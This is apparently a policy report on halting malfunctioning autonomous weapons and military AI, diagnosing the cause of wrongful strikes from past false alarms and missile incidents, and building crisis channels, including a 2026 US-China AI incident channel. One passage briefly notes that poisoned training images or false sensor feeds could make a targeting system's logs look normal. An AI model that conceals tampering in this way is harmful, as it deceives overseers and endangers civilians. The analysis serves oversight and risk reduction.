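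The objection is serious, but its strength depends on the mix of friendly aircraft and incoming missiles. Over Iraq in 2003, friendly sorties outnumbered ballistic missile engagements by more than 4,000 to one, so extra caution about firing on aircraft added fairly little risk. A battery defending Kyiv during a night raid is in a very different position, and its crew might reasonably accept a higher risk of error.

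Several design choices can reduce the cost of a halt:

- **Cover the gap.** Another battery, preferably with different software, takes over the sector before the suspect one stops, unless the suspect one is firing at friendly or civilian targets at that moment.
- **Stop only what has failed.** A battery might keep its defences against missiles aimed directly at it while suspending everything else. This works only if the fault does not affect the classification, as it did in both Patriot shootdowns.
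- **Authenticate the order.** Cryptographic codes make it hard for an enemy to send a false halt. They do not prevent jamming, so the crew also needs a physical switch.
- **Allow for brief interruptions.** A weapon that tolerates five minutes without contact is harder to disable by jamming than one that stops after ten seconds, though a faulty weapon would also stay active for longer.

None of these removes the trade-off. Air-defence crews need instructions that reflect the threat they face, and a commander could tighten or relax those instructions each day. Attack drones are a simpler case, because if one stops by mistake, its owner usually loses only the drone and a chance to attack, whereas a faulty one that carries on may kill civilians. A reasonable default would be for attack drones to stop whenever there is doubt.

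### What current rules require

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an attack within the time and area their commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or get further input from its operator. Trained operators must have clear procedures for deactivating functions, and the display must show the system's status. The department's ethical principles, which the directive incorporates, also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. Before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct such behaviour.

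The directive sets no maximum time for a halt, and it has some notable gaps.

- It does not apply to cyber tools, mines or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion probably covers most decision-support software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that fuses data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which would help close this gap.
- Operator-supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks do not need the extra senior approval, although they must meet the design rules. Patriot appears to fall into this group when it defends a base.
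- The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on notification of such waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) limited attacks by time but not by area. The 2023 revision added a limit by area but dropped a rule that barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets after losing communications. The omission may matter less than it seems, because a weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing communications would now count as autonomous and would normally need senior approval, though nothing in the directive prevents officials from approving it.

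In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement. Its February draft called on states to build military AI so that they could disengage or deactivate systems showing unintended behaviour. The November version calls for "appropriate safeguards" against failures and mentions deactivation as an example, so a state could follow it without giving every system an off-switch.

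On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but public reporting does not establish whether the Pentagon met it or what a new text would say about deactivation. The memorandum aims to speed up the adoption of AI, but it also requires systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor them and take corrective action. It also defines "AI incident response", but its public text does not assign that work to anyone.

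The memorandum also says that no company or adversary may have the ability to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. This protects against enemies who might trigger a halt, but it also prevents a supplier who discovers a dangerous fault from switching the system off. The policy follows a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to remove contractual safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts. If suppliers cannot halt a system, they need a phone number they can call at any hour to reach an officer with the authority to act.

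In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned against a rapid update and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or curtailed operators' judgement. His office says he also asked whether the department had assessed the danger that adversaries would deliberately cause incidents with autonomous weapons. Better rules would help only if programmes followed them, and a congressional watchdog found in October 2026 that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to Eisner (2026).

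The Pentagon plans to create an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo issued around the start of December set deadlines for establishing it. While the command is still being set up, the department could decide who may order a halt across several services at once and how quickly every unit must confirm it.

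## Finding out what happened before responding

While operators are still trying to halt a weapon that has hit the wrong target, two governments have to work out why it fired. It may have malfunctioned, someone may have hacked it, an officer may have used it without authority, or its government may have ordered an attack. The injured state may start a war if it mistakes a malfunction for a deliberate attack, and may leave its people exposed to a second strike if it makes the opposite mistake.

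If a patrol drone fires on a ferry, the evidence can help investigators work out why. If the drone malfunctioned, its log should show that the software labelled the ferry a missile boat. If someone hacked it, the log may contain commands from an unfamiliar source, or engineers may find that the software differs from the version they approved. If a local officer acted without authorisation, there would be a record of the officer's command but no matching order from headquarters. A deliberate attack would often come with other preparations, such as warships leaving port.

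Neither government has all of this evidence. The drone's owner has the logs and can question its officers, while the ferry's government has the wreckage, the survivors and perhaps a radar track. The delays in the table are rough estimates.

| Evidence | What it can show | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar and satellite tracks | Whether anyone fired, and from where | Minutes | Reveal little about intent |
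| Behaviour of other forces | Whether the incident is part of a larger attack | Minutes to hours | A limited attack can look like an accident |
| System logs | What the software detected and which commands it received | Minutes to hours for the owner, perhaps never for the injured state | The owner can alter or withhold them |
| Debris | The type of weapon | Hours to days | Both sides may use the same type |
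| Intercepted communications | Whether anyone gave an order | Hours to weeks | An autonomous weapon may need no order at the time |
| Tests to reproduce the fault | Why the system failed | Weeks to months | The fault may not recur |

### How officers recognised false nuclear alarms

The best records of officials working under pressure to find out what happened come from nuclear warning systems. None of these systems used modern AI, and their crews had an easier question to answer because they needed to know only whether an attack was under way.

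The American missile warning system used satellites to detect the heat of a missile's engine and radars to track the missile itself, so a fault in one was unlikely to appear in the other. Ambiguous readings were common. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), counted 147 conferences about possible threats to North America in 18 months, on top of 3,703 routine ones.

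On 9 November 1979, a simulation of a mass Soviet attack somehow entered the live warning system at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that ran it, and appeared on screens as real. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes an account by Robert Gates, later defense secretary, in which national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski heard that 2,200 missiles were coming. He was a minute from calling President Carter when he learned that other warning systems had detected no launches. Officers had checked the raw satellite data and contacted the radar sites, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The Union of Concerned Scientists puts the time between the alarm and the satellite check at six minutes.

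The alarm of 3 June 1980 took longer to end. Accounts differ on some details, and the times below come mainly from the reconstruction in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023).

| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | A screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, shows two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 02:27 | Strategic Air Command orders bomber crews to start their engines |
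| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| 02:31 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a higher-level conference |
| 02:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally rules out an attack |
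| 02:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that sent messages from NORAD to the other command posts. NORAD tested the lines by constantly sending a message that reported zero missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater that all the command posts had recognised the data as false within minutes, because no satellite or radar had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Only the sensor check would have helped much in 1979, because the simulation looked like a real attack.

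The alert lasted 33 minutes, longer than it should have if everyone knew the data were false. Hart and Goldwater describe the 02:49 conference as a way of ending the incident, but *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* calls that description far too generous. It says officers were following checklists that assumed the Soviet Union could attack at any minute and gave no instructions for a screen that nobody trusted. Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false missiles reappeared, and bomber crews started their engines again. The Air Force then told duty officers at Strategic Air Command that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's messages with direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

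Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov told his superiors that he believed the alarm was false. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar showed nothing, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. The satellite had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that radar would have picked up real missiles only some minutes later, so the lack of a radar signal was weak evidence at first. Officers at several higher levels would also have assessed the alarm, so Petrov was not the only barrier to a launch.

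On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar crew detected a rocket off Norway that resembled an American Trident missile. It was a research rocket for studying the northern lights. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) recounts that Norway's foreign ministry had announced the project a month earlier, but the Nuclear Museum reports that the notice never reached the radar crews, probably because of a bureaucratic error. Russia put its nuclear forces on alert, and President Yeltsin received the suitcase used to command them, according to EUCOM, the US military command for Europe. The engineering site GlobalSpec reports that radar technicians eventually told Yeltsin the rocket was heading out to sea, and that experts disagree about how close the incident came to a nuclear exchange. Kahl's proposal that the United States and China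 notify each other of exercises with AI-enabled systems could fail in the same way if a notice never got past a foreign ministry.

Political tension also affects how people read the evidence. Officers doubted the 1979 warning from the beginning partly because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Petrov had no such reassurance in 1983, which *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes as a time of high tension, when the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. Armed drones of rival states are most likely to meet when relations are already bad, so the people investigating an AI incident will probably work in conditions closer to those of 1983.

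### Why AI makes the cause harder to find

Petrov could dismiss a warning of five missiles because nobody would start a nuclear war with so few. A single drone firing on a single ship offers no such clue, since a malfunction and a limited attack would look the same.

AI can also remove the independence that made the sensor checks useful. Suppose satellites and radars each give a convincing false picture of an attack on one day in 1,000. If their faults are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But suppose officers see only the output of an AI model that combines the two feeds, and the model itself produces a false attack on one day in 1,000. They will then see a false attack about once every three years, with no separate sensor data to check it against. In 1980 the command posts could see some of the sensor data directly, and armed forces that adopt AI for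 warning would do well to keep a display that allows this.

Kahn (2022) argues in *Mending the “Broken Arrow”* that when an automated system goes wrong, it can be hard to tell whether anyone planned the action, particularly if the state using the system poorly understands it. Corrupted data make this harder. If an intruder has tampered with the images used to train a targeting model, or fed false readings to its sensors, the log may show the software working as designed. The system's owner may then sincerely report a malfunction when a third party caused the strike.

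Engineers may also be unable to reproduce the fault. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that after four months investigators could not replicate the failure of November 1979. He could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, although popular accounts still blame a technician who loaded the wrong tape. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in July 1980 that the chip suspected in that June's failure had not failed again in tests either. To reproduce an AI failure, engineers would need the exact version of the model, its settings and the sensor data it received. If the model has since been updated, or has kept learning in service, the version that failed may no longer exist.

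These difficulties help a government that wants to disguise an attack, because it can blame the software and its rival may be unable to prove otherwise. The government's later behaviour is some guide to whether the excuse is true. A state that believes its drones are faulty has good reason to ground every drone running the same software. If it keeps flying them, the injured state should doubt the explanation.

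### Error logs and a shared list of incidents

In his reply to Sisson, Sun proposes an error log that would sort failures by nature and impact. Regular assessment reports would cover errors that nobody can explain, such as a missile defence system's failure to recognise an incoming threat. He argues that, over time, these records would help distinguish a model's limitations from the effects of unexpected outside factors.

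The records would be most useful if they predated the crisis. Suppose the patrol drone's log listed 11 earlier cases in which it misidentified boats when the sun was low. Its government could then show that the attack on the ferry fitted a known pattern of errors, although it would also have to explain why it had kept using the drone. But a rival that saw the records could use them to work out how to confuse the drone.

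Sun proposes crisis channels that carry technical evidence of a malfunction but does not specify what that evidence would be. He also recommends combining data from different domains and building shared awareness of the situation, so leaders can judge in real time why a system has activated. That could help, provided each source remains visible on its own. Otherwise, one faulty model could mislead everyone who relies on the combined picture.

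Kahl proposes that the United States and China agree on a list of failure modes and incidents, with common definitions of intentional, accidental and unauthorised acts. This would keep a dispute over terms from adding to the crisis. For example, if an officer jams a neighbouring country's radar without orders, his government may call it an accident while the other country calls it an attack.

The list would need finer categories than Sisson's, which group accidental and unauthorised acts together. A malfunction can recur on any system with the same software, whereas an unauthorised act calls for control over the officer responsible. Separate entries for interference by a third party and for "cause not yet known" would also help. A government that could report an unknown cause without embarrassment would have less reason to offer a guess it might later have to withdraw.

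### What a state could show its rival

Kahl suggests that the two countries exchange the principles and documented processes by which they test military AI, but "not code". A rival that received these test procedures in peacetime would know what kinds of failure the other country already looks for, though the procedures would not explain a particular strike.

After an incident, a state could start with the steps that reveal least about its weapons. Grounding a drone fleet reveals almost nothing about how the drones work. Releasing the flight path, the software version and the time operators ordered a halt reveals only a little more. The image that led the drone to fire would be far more persuasive, but it would also show how good the camera is. Letting outside experts run the targeting model themselves would be the riskiest step, and few armed forces would agree to it.

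Cryptography could make the logs more credible. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. A state could send its rival or a neutral country a hash of each drone's log every hour. The hashes would reveal little beyond the number of drones in service. After an incident, the state could release the log for the relevant hour, and the recipient could confirm that nobody had edited it since the hash was sent. A matching hash would not prove that the original log was accurate, and a government planning an attack could prepare a false one.

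### The missile at Przewodów

The public explanation for a missile strike can change quickly, as it did in Poland in November 2022, although AI does not appear to have played any part in that case. At 15:40 on 15 November, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, a missile landed in the Polish village of Przewodów, near the Ukrainian border, and killed two people. Poland's foreign ministry called it "Russian-made" and summoned the Russian ambassador, Meduza (2022) reported. This was accurate but easy to misread, because Ukraine's air defences also used Russian-made missiles. Ukraine's President Zelenskyy blamed Russia, and the Associated Press reported that Russian missiles had killed the two people but later corrected its report, according to Fox News' *Associated Press issues correction after reporting Russian missiles killed two people*.

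President Biden was the first senior leader to express doubt publicly. At 02:53 Polish time, about 11 hours after the explosion, he told reporters in Bali that the trajectory made a launch from Russia unlikely (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on the Explosion and Loss of Life*, 2022). Later on 16 November, Poland's President Duda said the missile had "very likely" come from Ukrainian air defence (Semafor, *Polish president says blast ‘very likely’ caused by Ukrainian air defense*, 2022). NATO (2022) scheduled a press conference for about 12:30, nearly 21 hours after the explosion, where Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg gave the same preliminary finding. Polish prosecutors confirmed it in September 2023.

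In NATO's transcript, Stoltenberg gave several reasons for the alliance's restraint. The missile had not behaved like one aimed at NATO territory, and there was no sign that Russia was preparing to attack the alliance. He had spoken to Duda and Biden the night before, and he and Duda had agreed to wait for the investigation. NATO had also rehearsed for accidents of this kind. NATO and Polish forces went on alert, according to Kyiv Independent's *Duda says no signs that Nov. 15 missile landing in Poland*, but no member called for formal consultations under Article 4 of the alliance's treaty.

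An AI incident between rivals would probably be harder to resolve. Once investigators knew that Ukraine had fired the missile, they had little reason to suspect that the strike was deliberate, because Ukraine depended on Polish support. If the track had led back to a Russian launcher, the same evidence would not have shown whether Russia had attacked Poland or lost control of a missile. NATO's members also had a strong interest in avoiding war with Russia, so the case does not show that evidence alone would restrain a government looking for a reason to strike.

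The case also shows how reluctant governments are to share what they know. Stoltenberg declined to describe the debris or the trajectory because the investigation was continuing. DW's *Ukraine updates* reported that Zelenskyy, who disputed the finding, asked for access to the site and to his partners' data. A hostile government would probably be even less willing than a friendly one to accept such a finding without the data.

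### How long to wait for evidence

Some warnings leave almost no time. In October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. William Odom, the White House aide who took the call, said it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The following month's satellite check took six minutes, which would have been too long in this case. If a drone attacks a ferry, the ferry's government can usually wait hours or days before responding, unless the drone or others like it may fire again.

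A government can calculate how certain it should be that a strike was deliberate before it retaliates. Let *p* be the probability that the strike was deliberate. If it was, waiting allows a second strike that kills *D* people. If it was an accident, retaliating at once starts a needless war that kills *R* people. Immediate retaliation leads to fewer expected deaths than waiting only if *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *R*, so *p* must exceed *R* ÷ (*R* + *D*). With invented figures of 2,000 for *R* and 500 for *D*, the government would have to be more than 80 per cent sure that the strike was deliberate. If shelters and air defences reduced *D* to 100, the threshold would rise to about 95 per cent, so measures that protect civilians also give investigators more time.

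The calculation is biased toward early retaliation because it assumes that retaliating prevents the second strike and kills no one if the attack was deliberate. But waiting is worthwhile only if evidence is likely to arrive. A government that expects a radar track within the hour has good reason to wait, while one that could learn more only from a rival's secret logs may gain little from another week. Forces can take precautions in the meantime, although RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, warns that an opponent may mistake these precautions for preparations to escalate.

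Several signs suggest that officials are rushing a diagnosis:

- All the evidence comes through one system, as the false missile counts did in June 1980.
- Officials treat the make of a weapon as proof of who fired it, or the identity of the shooter as proof of intent.
- Nobody has listed what evidence would point to an accident, or asked the other side for it.
- The response intensifies although no new evidence has arrived, as it did at 02:49 on 3 June 1980.
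- Investigators blame a single chip or technician before anyone has reproduced the failure. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that American defence officials used such explanations to avoid admitting that their organisations had failed.

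## Talking to the other government

If a drone fires on a foreign ferry, a message from the drone's owner in the first hour can give the ferry's government a reason to wait before retaliating. It can also save lives directly by letting rescue ships from both countries approach the wreck without either navy mistaking them for an attacking force.

### What a crisis channel has to do

The message must reach a person who can order forces to hold back, or who can reach such a person at any hour. Job titles are a poor guide to who has that authority. The US secretary of defense is in the chain of command, for example, but China's defense minister does not command troops; the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, does.

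The recipient must also be able to confirm that the message is genuine, since a forged threat could do more harm than no message. Coordinates, times and software versions have to arrive without errors, so text is better than speech, particularly when the two sides need interpreters. The channel has to keep working when cables fail, when one side is jamming the other's signals, and when politicians are reluctant to talk.

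Governments use four main kinds of channel, and none of them does all of this well.

| Channel | Who talks | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader hotline | Presidents or prime ministers | Decisions that only leaders can take, such as calling off a retaliation | Leaders know few technical details |
| Military line | Ministers, commanders or duty officers | Stopping fire and keeping forces apart | Governments often cut military contact when relations sour |
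| Notification centre | Staff on duty day and night | Sending exact facts in an agreed format | Staff cannot take decisions |
| Incident channel | Officials whom the two governments name in advance | Reporting and explaining one kind of accident | Officials may disagree about what counts as an incident |

Governments can use several of these channels in turn. After the attack on the ferry, a duty officer could report within minutes that the drones had stopped flying. A notification centre could then send the flight path, and the two leaders could talk once they had facts to discuss.

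A message can fail at several points, and the equipment is often not the weakest. In an invented example, the line works 95 per cent of the time, and someone answers 60 per cent of the time when it does. The recipient accepts 70 per cent of those messages as genuine, and 80 per cent of the accepted messages reach a decision-maker in time. Multiplying these figures gives a 32 per cent chance of success. Perfect equipment would raise that only to 34 per cent, but having someone answer 90 per cent of the time would raise it to 48 per cent.

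### Three agreements from the Cold War

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offering terms for a settlement. On 20 June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum setting up a direct link between Washington and Moscow for use in emergencies. Each promised to keep its end working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government.

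The Washington–Moscow hotline was originally a teleprinter link, although films usually show a red telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, and the recipient translated the message. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. The backup was needed because a Danish bulldozer operator and a Finnish farmer each cut the cable by accident. Operators sent test messages every hour to detect faults quickly.

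The link had its first serious test in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and killed 34 of its crew. Israel called the attack a mistake. President Johnson used the link to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were flying toward the ship only to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have concluded that the United States was entering the war. An AI incident would call for a similar message, one that is prompt, specific and about forces the other side can observe for itself.

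The 1963 memorandum did not specify which events the two governments had to report. They addressed this on 30 September 1971 in an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, which made the link the main channel for urgent notices. It committed each side to:

- notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war;
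- make every effort to render the weapon harmless or destroy it;
- notify the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or showed signs of interference, and this could create such a risk;
- announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

The word "unexplained" would be especially useful in an agreement on AI, because a government would have to report an incident before its engineers knew the cause. But the state that has the incident also judges whether it is dangerous enough to report. After newspapers revealed the false alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to complain about it.

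The Incidents at Sea agreement of 25 May 1972 dealt with a more routine danger, harassment and collisions between Soviet and American warships. It barred crews from simulating attacks, such as by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and from shining searchlights at a ship's bridge. Ships shadowing a foreign vessel had to keep clear of it and use agreed signals. The two navies reported collisions through their naval attachés and met every year to review incidents.

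The agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions, according to CNAS, but Soviet warships were still shouldering American ships aside in the 1980s. CNAS also warns that a rule might make a crisis worse if a state treats a breach as grounds for escalating. The yearly reviews, which continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, probably helped limit that danger by giving naval officers a regular place to raise complaints.

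In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff exchange notifications at any hour. Washington and Moscow extended this system to cyber incidents in 2013. In October 2016 Washington used it to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. Moscow received the message, but it did not settle the dispute. The cyber channel is perhaps the closest precedent for an AI incident channel, because cyber incidents also involve software whose behaviour is hard to attribute.

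### Proving that a message is genuine

On 28 November 2008, during the terrorist attacks on Mumbai, a hoaxer posing as India's foreign minister telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. The hoaxer managed this without AI, which has since made such calls easier to fake. In 2025 the US State Department warned its diplomats that an impostor had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing in messages to three foreign ministers.

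Kahl's proposed voice and text checks address this threat. The simplest check is to hang up and call back on a number that the two governments exchanged in peacetime. For written messages, a digital signature offers stronger protection:

1. Each government creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key in secure hardware and hands the public key to the other side in person.
2. When an officer sends a message, the terminal uses the private key to compute a signature from the text.
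3. The recipient's terminal checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one word.
4. The signed text includes the time and a serial number, so an intruder cannot record an old message and send it again.

Officers on a voice call could use paired code cards to verify each other's identity. One reads out a challenge, and the other gives the matching reply. The 1963 link had similar protection from one-time tapes, rolls of random characters that operators used to encode messages and never reused. A forger without the right tape could produce only gibberish.

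A valid signature shows that a message came from the right terminal, but not that its contents are true or that the sender had authority. The checks can also reject genuine messages, for instance because a key has expired or a new duty officer cannot find the cards. Both governments therefore need a rule for messages that fail the check. A sensible rule would be to treat the message as unconfirmed and ask about it through a second channel, since a failed check is weak evidence of deception.

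### The balloon call

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Washington said it was a surveillance craft, while Beijing said it was a civilian weather craft blown off course. The Pentagon immediately requested a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. On 7 February it announced that China had declined. Two days later China's defence ministry said it had declined because the United States had insisted on using force and so had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

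China seems to have refused the call as a protest, and there is no sign that the equipment failed. A protest would fit CNAS's view that Beijing treats military links as a reward for less hostile behaviour. China had already cancelled several military contacts in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two presidents agreed to restore them, but the countries' defence ministers did not hold a substantive conversation until April 2024, 14 months after Austin's request.

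A written notice can reach a minister who will not take a phone call. If the two militaries had agreed always to accept written messages, the Pentagon could have delivered its explanation even while Wei refused to talk. The most urgent statement after an AI malfunction might be only a few words long, such as "we have grounded all drones of this type".

### The missile that India launched by accident

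In March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, which flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan. AI played no known part in the launch. The first two times below are in Pakistani local time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March, 18:43 | Pakistani air defence detects a fast-moving object over India |
| 9 March, 18:50 | The missile comes down near the town of Mian Channu, damaging property but killing nobody |
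| 10 March | Pakistan's military spokesman makes the incident public and asks India to explain |
| 10–11 March | Pakistan's foreign ministry summons India's chargé d'affaires |
| 11 March, evening | India's defence ministry says a technical malfunction during routine maintenance caused an accidental launch |
| 12 March | Pakistan calls for a joint investigation and asks why India did not inform it immediately |
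| 15 March | India's defence minister tells parliament that the government is reviewing its procedures |
| 23 August | India dismisses three air force officers after an inquiry finds that they departed from procedure |

Pakistan learned of the launch from its own radar, and India explained it about two days later in a press statement. The two armies already had a hotline between their directors-general of military operations. India and Pakistan had also agreed in 2005 to give notice of ballistic missile tests, and in 2007 to report accidents with nuclear weapons. Neither agreement clearly applied to a conventional cruise missile. AI incidents could similarly go uncovered if agreements list particular weapons but leave out the software that several of them share.

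A call from India could hardly have helped anyone near Mian Channu take cover, because the missile landed seven minutes after Pakistan detected it. A call could still have shortened the two days in which Pakistan had to guess whether India had meant to fire and whether more missiles would follow. Pakistan chose not to retaliate, but the missile was unarmed and had killed no one. India's silence would have been far more dangerous if the missile had killed 100 people in Lahore.

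India has not fully explained the delay. Officers may have been slow to report an embarrassing mistake, or officials may have wanted to know the cause before they admitted anything. If officials were waiting to learn the cause, their account was still inaccurate, since the inquiry later blamed three officers rather than a technical malfunction. To avoid such delays, governments could give duty officers standing permission to send a first notice that says the launch was unintended, leaves the cause open, and otherwise includes only what the other side's radar can already detect.

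### Proposals for AI incidents

CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) proposes an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. The study notes that a human crew can follow broad guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but an autonomous system follows its programming even when the rules no longer make sense. Drones have already been involved in escalatory incidents in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz.

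Some of the 1972 rules would be easy to apply to drones. Programmers can write a minimum distance from foreign ships into a drone's software and stop it from making mock attack runs on ships it is only watching. Signals are harder, because a captain who flashes a warning at an uncrewed boat cannot tell whether its software has registered the signal. The agreement would need signals that machines can read, as well as a telephone number for the people responsible for the boat.

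In its later study, CNAS prefers to amend existing rules because states already accept them. The United States and China have memorandums on safety in air and maritime encounters, and both follow a multinational code for unplanned encounters at sea. CNAS recommends extending the two countries' agreements to uncrewed systems, adopting standard signals and defining zones that armed uncrewed systems would not enter.

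These rules would mainly help when both governments want to avoid a clash. CNAS doubts that any agreement would have stopped the Russian aircraft from interfering with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea in March 2023 and then colliding with it. Rules for ships and aircraft also don't cover decision-support systems or cyber tools.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists crisis hotlines and incident sharing among the measures that participants identified at a workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. It covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie chatbots and, increasingly, military software. Companies develop most of these models, so the paper assigns a role to AI laboratories as well as governments. A company may be the first to notice that its model is giving armed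 forces faulty advice, but a hotline between governments is of little use if nobody in the company knows whom to tell.

Incident sharing is slower than a hotline, but it lets governments and companies learn from a fault before it causes a crisis. States are reluctant to expose their capabilities. Shoker and colleagues see a partial way round this, because research on making models safe is separate from research on making them more powerful, and laboratories are often willing to publish their safety research.

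Kahl's proposed procedures for unintended effects would tell officials what to send over these channels. He does not set out a format, but the failures of 2022 and 2023 suggest what a first message should contain:

- what happened, where and when;
- whether the sender's system was responsible, or that the sender does not yet know;
- what the sender has halted, and how the recipient can check this;
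- where rescue ships or aircraft are heading;
- when the next message will come, so that silence until then causes no alarm.

Officials could translate such a form in advance and leave only the details blank. A duty officer could then complete it in a few minutes without an interpreter.

### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for AI incidents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls it "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council calls it a channel "for AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but the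 Chinese text does not use it.

The difference in names probably matters little in practice, since the Trump administration uses both terms for the same technology. The missing definition of an incident matters more. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet does not say what would count as one. Neither text excludes a drone firing on a ship, and in earlier talks the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats.

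Other signs suggest that the two governments designed the channel mainly for civilian AI models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side of the talks that prepared it. The first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent has described the channel as a way for each side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models, and that officials have not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert. It would be unwise to assume that the channel covers military incidents until one of the governments says so.

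Separately, the Chinese and US armed forces agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) describes the Chinese statement as one page long with few details.

Officials from the U.S. and Chinese militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November for the fourth meeting of their Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that Cynthia Carras, who directs China policy at the Pentagon, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei, and that they discussed additional communication channels. A statement from China's defence ministry, which Global Times (2026) published on 13 November, refers to avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation. Neither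 account mentions a signed agreement.

Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a Chinese account of the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, does not mention a signing either, so the memorandum was probably still unsigned then. Global Times mentions a possible visit to China by the US defense secretary, which would be a natural occasion to sign it.

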